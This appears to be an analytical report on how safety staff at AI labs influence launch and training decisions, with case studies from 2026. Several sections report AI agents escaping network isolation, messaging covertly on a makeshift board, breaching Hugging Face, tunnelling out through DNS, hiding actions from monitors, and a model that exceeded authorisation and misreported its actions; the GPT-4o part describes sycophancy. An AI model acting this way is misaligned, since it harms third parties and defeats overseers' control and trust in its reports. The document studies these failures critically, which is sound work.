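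Staff without a vote have little political capital, so they must be easier for the company to tolerate than to fire. *Ten people on the inside* argues that their measures must therefore use few resources, perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, and must not make other people's work harder, or the company will reverse them. Shlegeris concludes that ten such people are much better than none and could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful. Safety researchers elsewhere could multiply their effect by developing methods that a small team can adopt.

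Several commenters on the post disagreed. One thought that Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources" of safety-concerned staff at such a company. Another objected that almost anything useful would disrupt other people's work, because production systems are complicated and even getting the information for a safety check means interrupting busy people. The same commenter disputed the compute budget, arguing that ten people among 1,000 researchers would probably get less than 1% of the compute, perhaps 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other people's.

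A defender of the 3% replied that the ten could justify some requests, such as monitoring how employees use a model, on several grounds at once, and so obtain more than their headcount suggested. The commenter who proposed 0.3% still thought useful safety work was possible at that level, and that staff could probably review internal use of models after the fact without much disruption. Supporters accepted that some of the ten would need unusual political skill, since ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little.

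The exchange relies on judgement and experience rather than data, and the company is hypothetical. Still, the objection about workflows seems stronger than the one about compute. A company can give a small team some computing power and forget about it, but a check on a training run affects the people running it every day. Other commenters added that the company might keep information in separate departments, or decide that people worried about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them.

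OpenAI's conduct in 2026 complicates the claim that safeguards must place little burden on a lab. The monitoring it introduced after the Hugging Face break-in uses a lot of computing power and lets teams halt colleagues' work, so by Shlegeris's two conditions it should not have survived. But OpenAI had far more than ten safety staff and had just suffered a public security failure. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees also described having unusual freedom during a crisis, and said that measures adopted then tended to outlast it. A team that can't get a burdensome safeguard adopted this year may therefore benefit from having it ready for a future crisis.

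### Persuading colleagues the company needs

A safety researcher who can't stop a launch may know an engineer who can slow it down. The researcher can show the engineer the evidence and ask for something specific, such as two more weeks before the model goes onto the company's servers. If the engineer agrees, management faces an objection from someone it finds harder to replace. In the invented example, the objection would then come from the 20 core researchers instead of the 50 safety staff.

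Staff with scarce skills can change a decision because they are valuable to the company, but they may not realise it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarises an article warning that employees gradually learn to feel helpless if their company discourages criticism.

Senior allies matter at least as much. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), another interview study, a former ethics worker at a large technology company recalled that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a product launch. Without formal authority, individual workers had to persuade others themselves. Support from senior allies is also fragile, because an executive who protects a safety team can leave or lose an internal fight.

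A lawyer may be the most useful ally for staff without a vote. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that a single lawyer could override any amount of executive disagreement by calling something a legal requirement. Preparing for regulation was staff's most effective argument with product teams, but it failed where no law applied. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk in the near or medium term and a fix would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it done.

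Even colleagues who agree may keep quiet. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1974 article on political participation and protest, the economist Albert Hirschman explains that everyone benefits from a better policy whether or not they fought for it, so each person is tempted to leave the effort and risk to others. What looks like apathy, he notes, may be strong interest combined with the hope that someone else will act. If 40 engineers privately doubt a launch and each waits for another to object, management hears from none of them. Hirschman also saw that people sometimes suddenly find taking part in a protest rewarding in itself, and the effort and risk then stop deterring them.

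### Threatening to leave

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how leaving an organisation relates to speaking up within it. When an organisation is getting worse, its members can leave, which Hirschman calls "exit", or stay and try to change it, which he calls "voice". Loyalty makes them more willing to choose voice.

Being able to leave can give an employee more influence, since managers listen more carefully to someone who could soon work elsewhere. But people who leave can no longer argue inside the organisation. Hirschman observed that voice, his term for pressing for change from within, is "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members go. In one of his examples, the parents who care most about quality move their children from a declining public school to private schools. The public school loses the parents best able to say what was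 wrong, and its public funding gives it little financial reason to respond to their departure.

A lab could end up like that school. Suppose the safety staff with the strongest objections resign and the lab fills their posts from a long list of applicants. It loses some experience but hears fewer objections in meetings, which some executives may count as a gain. K would then be close to zero or negative. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern of OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers moving to Anthropic. If that is right, OpenAI may have lost some of the internal critics it most needed.

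In the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*, one participant had talked to many people who left AI companies they considered incautious, and usually advised against leaving a company with very few safety staff. The participant made an exception for Anthropic, because many people there would try to put reasonable measures in place even if one person left. On this view, the value of staying depends on who else would do the work. Another participant replied that people who quit knew from the inside how little they could achieve, so their departures may be evidence that staying was futile.

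Management also learns less when employees leave than when they speak up. Hirschman contrasts the rich detail a complaint can supply with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He thinks detail matters most where even the producer doesn't know how to do the job well, as in day care for small children. Frontier AI safety seems to fit that description. A researcher who says which test was inadequate gives the lab something to fix, while one who leaves for "personal reasons" does not. Hirschman was writing mainly about customers, though, and a company has more power over its employees than over its customers. A manager can treat a complaint as disloyalty, so employees who are loyal, or want to seem loyal, may stay silent.

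Staff can change a decision by threatening to leave if management hears the threat in time, believes it, and expects their departure to hurt the lab. Staff who would forfeit unvested shares may be bluffing. Those with scarce skills and an offer from a rival are more convincing, especially if several would leave together. A resignation after a launch can't change the decision to launch, but it may make the next launch harder.

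Automation may be changing how effective such a threat is. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), frontier labs acknowledge that their AI agents' total running time far exceeds their employees' working time, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. If agents can do most of a researcher's work, her threat to leave is less effective. But if the lab depends on a few people who know how to direct the agents, those people gain leverage, which would help safety staff only if they were among them.

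Political scientists disagree about whether people must be able to leave easily to have power. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* argues that people who cannot easily leave have more reason to organise and speak together, and criticises scholars who conclude that power comes only from being able to leave easily. His argument implies that unvested shares at a lab may weaken a researcher's threat to resign while giving her a reason to join colleagues in objecting. Leaving can also prompt protest. Hirschman later acknowledged that the growing number of people leaving East Germany in 1989 prompted those who stayed to demand change.

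### Going over management's heads

If management refuses, an employee can take the matter to directors, a regulator or the public. Directors may judge the risk differently from the executives and, at a company like OpenAI, can reverse the decision. A regulator may be able to impose penalties, which raise L by making the company bear more of the harm it would cause. Publicity mainly raises K, by driving away customers, embarrassing executives and angering colleagues.

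A clear safety commitment is especially useful to staff without a vote because, even if they can't enforce it, they can use it to show someone else that the company has broken it. A researcher who tells a director that a model is too dangerous is asking the director to prefer the researcher's judgement to the chief executive's. If the researcher can say that the policy requires a test and nobody ran it, the director has a fact to check.

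Fear of retaliation often stops staff from raising concerns. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework 25% for its speak-up culture because its policy on raising concerns doesn't guarantee anonymity or protection against retaliation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) looks at formal dissent channels in the US government, including one for Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff to report possible safety failures. Fear has often deterred people from using such channels, and retaliation has occasionally happened even where agencies formally prohibit it.

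Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving the full record of each decision to an independent supervisor and publishing only a summary. The public would learn that someone had challenged the decision and which executive had overruled the warning, but not who gave it. This protects a junior researcher from public exposure, but may not protect her from her manager, who probably heard her give the warning.

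Information can also reach people who cannot use it. A journalist may publish a worrying test result without knowing how unusual it is, and a director may receive a 200-page report the night before a launch. If an employee goes public without the evidence, the company can say she misunderstood, and confidentiality rules may keep her from showing otherwise.

Leaks can also make later objections harder. A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested that a company worried about leaks, and able to automate much of its work, might move its most advanced project to a small trusted group. Safety staff outside that group would not know what the company was building, so they would have nothing to report.

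## What has happened when staff warned against going ahead?

OpenAI's executives have received safety warnings from staff and gone ahead anyway. Other warnings there never reached anyone who could stop the work. In another case, managers weighed a vague objection against good test results and went ahead, a decision they later called wrong.

The remedy depends on what happened to the warning. If an executive overruled a sound warning, a safety officer with the right to refuse might have changed the outcome. If the warning never left the team that noticed the problem, that right would have made no difference, and the company needed a better way to pass on bad news. If management rejected the warning for good reasons, there may be nothing to fix, even if things later went wrong.

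### Two employees' emails about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during capability tests. The executives told them that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in the New York Times, made the exchange public in September 2026.

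The evidence for the warning is stronger than the evidence for what followed. The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concern. In the full article, which the Indian news site DT Next carried, they don't name the executives who answered or make clear whether they saw the answer in writing. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

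OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took any safety concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting one. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. In his published comments, he neither confirmed nor disputed the exchange with the two employees.

They also told the reporters that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that OpenAI had dismissed these or acted too slowly. The article doesn't give the number of times each happened, or the number of warnings executives rejected without any harm following. If staff raised 50 concerns in a year and two of them came before accidents, an executive could have had good reasons for rejecting most of the 50.

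The executives' reported answer makes that defence difficult here. They cited the schedule, which was a reason to hurry but did not address the risk. They did not reply that the monitoring was adequate or that the models were too weak to do damage. Unless the emails contain more than the Times reported, management seems to have overruled the warning without answering it.

Executives sometimes act on staff warnings. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns.

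### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies of each model as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access and mostly without contact with each other. They got around both restrictions, exchanging messages on an improvised message board and going online to look for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. That search led them to break into Hugging Face's servers.

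According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of those servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use only, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Staff had several chances to notice what was happening. The table draws on Axios' report and OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

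| Date in 2026 | Who saw something | What they saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July problem did not know about the board |
| 27 June | On-call staff | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the board | Decided that the test did not need to stop |
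| 5 July | The security team | An internal service that had failed under heavy agent activity | Repaired and rebuilt the service, after which the tests resumed |
| 19 July | Security staff | An alert about unusual use of login credentials | Investigated, began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between the third and fourth of these dates.

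In the public accounts, no executive overruled anyone in May or June. The team that saw the message board in May had useful information that didn't reach the people responsible for responding to security incidents. WIRED reports that the reason is unclear. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote of early July that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

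The decision on 27 June was a different kind of mistake. The on-call staff knew about the board and could decide whether to stop the test, and they judged that it could continue. They may have had good reasons, given what they knew that day.

OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much it blames itself. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could".

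Outsiders can't settle the matter, because OpenAI asked the independent investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that OpenAI set the terms of their work and let them into its offices for only a few days. Their 91-page report is the most detailed account of the attack, but the missed signs in May and June and the employees' emails fell outside its scope.

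In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, alongside its pauses and new monitoring requirements. Those rules address the failures in the table more directly than a new veto over releases would.

### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

Frenkel and colleagues report that the two employees thought the monitoring was inadequate, but don't list the safeguards the employees wanted. OpenAI's own account supports the employees' concern about monitoring. Before the incident, the company had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the software on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack.

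OpenAI later calculated that the monitoring system it was running in August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A day is long enough to stop a test, so this is good evidence that monitoring could have helped.

It is weaker evidence about the monitoring that the employees could have had in the spring, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching such behaviour while it was investigating. An earlier version might have flagged the activity later or missed it altogether.

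An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the agents, but the test continued. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule only after the incident. Without that rule, the test might also have continued after a second alert in July.

The emails also may not have been about these tests. The executives talked about releasing models on time, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. If the employees were worried about tests of a commercial model, OpenAI could have granted their request in full and still left the research model unmonitored. But if OpenAI had improved monitoring for one set of tests, it might well have extended it to others.

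Monitoring these tests, with a rule to stop them when nobody could explain an alert, would therefore probably have prevented the attack or cut it short. It is much less certain that agreeing to the employees' request would have led to both the monitoring and the rule.

The executives refused because they wanted to save time, which looks like a poor reason in hindsight. OpenAI later wrote that its response to the incident had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring would have taken some computing power and engineers' time, but the tests could still have gone ahead. Unlike the stronger safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, monitoring need not have changed what the tests measured.

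### A researcher's warning about monitoring

Tomek Korbak worked on safety at OpenAI and was its main technical contact with METR during the investigation. He says he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, which is related to the problem in the emails but different from it. Software that monitors a model's reasoning is useful only while that reasoning is readable and reflects what the model will do, so a company could monitor every test and still miss the danger.

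OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues around the start of October 2026, and he believes his warnings were the reason. The company denies this, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It said publicly that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute.

In his public statement, Korbak doesn't say whom he warned or how they responded, so it is unclear whether management overruled him, agreed with him or never heard the details. After the dismissals, the three urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, among other things. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whether OpenAI acts on them will be better evidence than either side's account of the dismissals.

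### Older complaints about security

Some OpenAI employees complained about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). The employees thought that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology relatively easily. They took their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

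In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a warning memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked into the company and took details about its GPT-4 model. Three people described the memo to Reuters, whose story NDTV republished in full. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only internal chat channels open to the whole company.

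Part of the complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Management had a reasonable case for leaving much of this unchanged, because open discussion helps a lab attract researchers and make discoveries, and restrictions slow everyone down. OpenAI also says it kept much of its most sensitive work, including its model weights, in separate places with strict controls.

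That case has weakened over time. The size and complexity of the shared codebase may have deterred some intruders, but an AI agent can now search it. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached that code. A decision that was defensible in 2022 could therefore have been a mistake by 2026, even if nobody at OpenAI had revisited it. The company needed to reconsider old warnings as its models improved, even after it had answered them.

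Another complaint relates more directly to the Hugging Face attack. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools without anyone checking the changes for weaknesses. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews. One of Reuters' sources said that an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. The employees had spent years asking for more attention to security, but the move came only after the attack.

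Outsiders who reported weaknesses had similar trouble. Stuckey told Hacktron that it was "pretty sad" the firm had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid a reward of $6,500. The Objective-See Foundation found a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history. Its report sat in OpenAI's official programme for reporting flaws until one of the foundation's analysts wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded.

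### Two launches of GPT-4o

Complaints that OpenAI rushed its tests go back at least to the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. In July of that year, The Washington Post reported, based on unnamed insiders, that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. The episode is evidence of pressure on safety staff, similar to what the two employees described in 2026, but it doesn't show that the tests missed anything. OpenAI has since replaced the version of its safety framework that applied then.

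OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a better case for studying a rejected warning, because the company described its reasoning in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could harm people already in distress.

Before launching a new version of a model, OpenAI ran automated tests, gave it to a small number of users, and had experienced staff talk to it at length. These staff were mostly specialists in how models should behave, not safety staff in the strict sense. The automated test results looked good and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.

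OpenAI considered holding the update back because of this but decided to launch. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call".

Trusting measurements over a vague feeling can be reasonable, especially when a company can undo the change in a day. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post that he thought the biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the measurements could detect. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Users also tend to like a model that agrees with them, so they would probably like a sycophantic update.

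A hypothetical example shows how much the testers' unease should have counted. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious flaw of this kind, and that testers feel uneasy about eight of those 10 and about 18 of the 90 sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 8 in 26, or about 31%. If users like flawed and sound updates equally often, their approval doesn't lower that figure. A 31% chance would justify at least a few more days of testing.

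Judging by these numbers, OpenAI considered the warning but gave it too little weight. Its account of the main facts is credible, since a company has little reason to invent its own mistake. It is less reliable on how strongly the testers objected, because "slightly off" may understate what they said. OpenAI also doesn't say who made the decision.

The testers had no formal way to stop the launch. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. After the update failed, OpenAI promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and even when the measurements looked good. Staff could cite that promise before a release, but it did not cover how OpenAI monitored a model during internal tests, which the two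 employees wrote to executives about in 2026.

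## Why have companies held models back, and did safety staff cause it?

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety researchers found that the model misled users and went beyond what they had authorised. The researchers very probably changed the outcome, though OpenAI might have acted on their findings without a promise to do so. OpenAI also paused training of some of its best models twice that year, both times after security incidents, so it is harder to tell how much the safety staff or the safety framework contributed. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed delays, but in less detail.

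### What OpenAI stopped

A company can withhold a model from customers while still training it, or stop training it while employees still use it. OpenAI's decisions to hold models back in 2026 differed widely in what they stopped.

| Decision | What stopped | What could continue | When it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause after the Hugging Face break-in in July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some research, under new controls | After two weeks |
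| Hold on the largest planned training run | That run | Smaller training runs and tests | 28 August |
| Restrictions on Astra from 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra work that met them | In stages; OpenAI released the model on 3 September |
| Pause after an agent reached the internet on 20 September | Training, testing and tool-based use of the most capable models | Use without tools | 1 October |
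| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced 28 September | The planned October release | Further training from the same base model | OpenAI still described the model as held back on 18 November |

Cancelling a release protects customers but does little to prevent accidents inside the lab. For example, the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for customers. A pause in training or internal use matters more for that kind of danger.

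### The summer pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided, workload by workload, what could resume. During the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, engineers attacked their own research environments to find weaknesses and extended the monitoring.

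OpenAI called the cost of meeting the new standards "great" but gave no total. Experts estimated that the computing power for investigating the break-in cost $4m to $15m, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That estimate leaves out the postponed training and the delay to Astra, which probably cost more.

The break-in clearly influenced the timing. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post lists the incident as one of the two reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who had just left his job as OpenAI's safety transparency lead, argued that the company fixes problems only when they emerge. The pause after the break-in fits his description.

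The break-in explains the restrictions on Astra less well, because Astra had no part in it. It can explain why OpenAI tightened its controls on all its strongest models, but not why OpenAI monitored Astra more widely than the rest. The likely reason is the finding that Astra might be Critical.

This is fairly good evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI did, and that OpenAI gave something up as a result. It isn't conclusive, because a careful company with no framework might also watch its most dangerous model more closely. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

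OpenAI also acted before its promise required it to, since it did not confirm that Astra was Critical until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then, experts had seen the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turn them into a working attack. In the same post, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later.

So when OpenAI publicly declared Astra Critical, it had already decided that the safeguards were adequate and had no need for a formal halt. It seems more likely that the prospect of a Critical finding made engineers build the safeguards early than that the company delayed the finding until it would no longer require a halt. OpenAI had restricted work on Astra during those 25 days, and further testing was a legitimate reason to wait.

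### An agent reaches a chatbot

The September pause began with a training exercise in which an OpenAI research model had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that after the model's searches failed, it found that the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses, still connected to the public internet. The model used that connection to send questions to an outside chatbot. After the chatbot answered that the capital of France is Paris, the model sent 18 more questions.

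The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule a month earlier. If the rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

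OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools, which was far more than the 30-minute rule required. The company explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

Embarrassment doesn't easily explain why OpenAI stopped the first run, because the public didn't know about the incident until 25 September. Embarrassment could have influenced the wider pause, which OpenAI announced in the same report that disclosed the incident. The pause also led to real security work, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments. Some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after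 the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

OpenAI itself judged that the conditions for restarting were met. It published its account of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after restarting. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

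Safety work contributed to this pause through monitoring, and no safety researcher seems to have persuaded a reluctant executive. Without the monitoring, OpenAI might not have learned that the model had reached the internet, and would have had no reason to pause.

### What researchers found in GPT-6.1 Astra

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two ways GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly which actions it had taken. It would also continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

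The model had improved in other ways. Mint reports that Jain told the newspaper it was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. A model that keeps trying is more useful for long tasks, but it may also continue when it should stop to ask, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

OpenAI has not publicly named the person who made the decision. Its framework assigns such decisions to the chief executive or a designee. The Journal reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, so safety staff supplied the evidence. That doesn't establish that they recommended cancellation or that anyone senior opposed them.

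The framework did not clearly require the cancellation. It sets binding thresholds for three kinds of capability, which do not include deception or exceeding instructions. The closest entries in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), such as "Undermining Safeguards", are research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing tests.

OpenAI wrote in September that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needs a "very high standard for alignment", because it could do serious damage even without a malicious user. GPT-6.1 Astra probably had similar abilities. If so, its tendency to exceed instructions would count against the claim that OpenAI had sufficiently reduced the risk of a cyberattack, and the framework would then indirectly forbid release.

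OpenAI made a more direct promise in 2025, after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, when it said it would treat faults such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch. The cancellation was consistent with that promise. But Jain's explanation, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, sounds more like a reference to an internal release standard than to either public commitment.

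### Was it a safety decision or a product decision?

According to thezvi, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described the cancellation in a television interview as part of the "normal course" of business. Altman said the company wasn't shipping the model because it would not have been good for users. If he was right, OpenAI would have made the same decision without any safety commitment.

The explanation is plausible, because a customer who asks an agent to tidy a database does not want it to delete records without permission and then give a false account of what it did. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and said it was "peculiar that we even debate this" (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

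However, even when a safety fault is also a product fault, somebody has to find it. GPT-4o's history suggests that users may like a flawed model at first, and they might also have liked GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence before discovering its false reports. Without the tests, OpenAI would probably have launched Astra in October as planned. The case is stronger evidence for the effect of safety staff than of a promise.

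The cancellation also did OpenAI relatively little harm. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company still had a new flagship to sell, and it hoped to use the same base model for later versions. It lost the sales that an improved model would have brought in and had to announce the cancellation on the eve of its developer conference, but abandoning GPT-6 would have hurt it much more. Safety staff might find it considerably harder to stop a model that had no recent predecessor.

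GPT-6 Astra's pre-release tests raise a further doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its instructions. In simulations, it completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Sometimes the model reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

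In one set of OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The institute's tests used different situations, so both results can be correct. The institute also switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and cancelled its successor for a broadly similar fault. Safety staff who can stop a launch with a bad test result therefore still need the company to accept that the test is the right one.

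### Pressure from outside

The timing of the lawsuits makes them a poor explanation for the decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, which was after all the decisions in the table. Florida's attorney general made a request to a court to halt ChatGPT's development at about the time OpenAI announced the cancellation, too late to explain the tests or the earlier pauses. But OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen such cases, especially after the break-in. A written warning from staff would also look bad in court if the company ignored it and someone was harmed.

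Government pressure could explain the summer pauses only if officials had been pressing OpenAI in private. OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, on 29 September, a day after the cancellation became public. The accord helps explain why OpenAI let outside assessors in that November, because the company cited it as a reason.

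OpenAI and Anthropic were also heading for stock-market listings in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company about to sell shares wants to avoid a scandal, but it also wants new products and growing revenue, so the listing could have been a reason either to launch GPT-6.1 Astra or to cancel it.

OpenAI had another reason to publicise its restraint. Earlier in September, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In late November, the company argued for common standards on the grounds that its September pause had set it back against competitors (Anews, 2026, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). If every lab had to take the same precautions, a careful lab would not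 fall behind. The argument is reasonable, but it also gives OpenAI an incentive to make the pause look like a large setback.

Public incidents are the most plausible outside influence, even on the cancellation. When Jain's team reported its results, OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had broken into another company, and had just suspended its most advanced training. Launching a model known to exceed its instructions would have been unusually risky for OpenAI's reputation. With less public attention, the same test results might have led to a warning in the system card and a launch on schedule. The cancellation may have required both the researchers' evidence and the public attention.

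### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's account of its own restraint changed during August 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic first argued that it could continue without a pause because its safeguards were solid enough, citing a 186-page risk report. On 31 August, in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

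The two positions are compatible, because a lab can suspend its riskiest exercises while it continues to train its best models. The timing suggests that an incident triggered the suspension. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had recently revealed that its model Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. A company that wants to avoid another breach has an obvious reason to halt tests of that kind, whether or not it has a safety framework.

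Anthropic later delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so the delay affected scaling more directly than a change to a few training exercises. The company told TechCrunch that it had made the decision independently of any security incidents, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026).

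If that is accurate, the delay could be better evidence of foresight than any of OpenAI's training pauses. But a six-week delay to pretraining can also have ordinary causes, such as late chips or unfinished data, and Anthropic's statement that no incident caused the delay doesn't show that safety staff did.

Meta's case is weaker evidence still. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that in mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so the example helped his argument that companies can look after safety themselves. The concerns may well have been sincere, but his remark doesn't show whether safety staff asked for the delay or what it cost.

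### Making a staff finding a condition

In most of these cases, staff produced evidence and executives decided how much it mattered. A safety case could change that by requiring evidence of safety before work continues. Before the pauses, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

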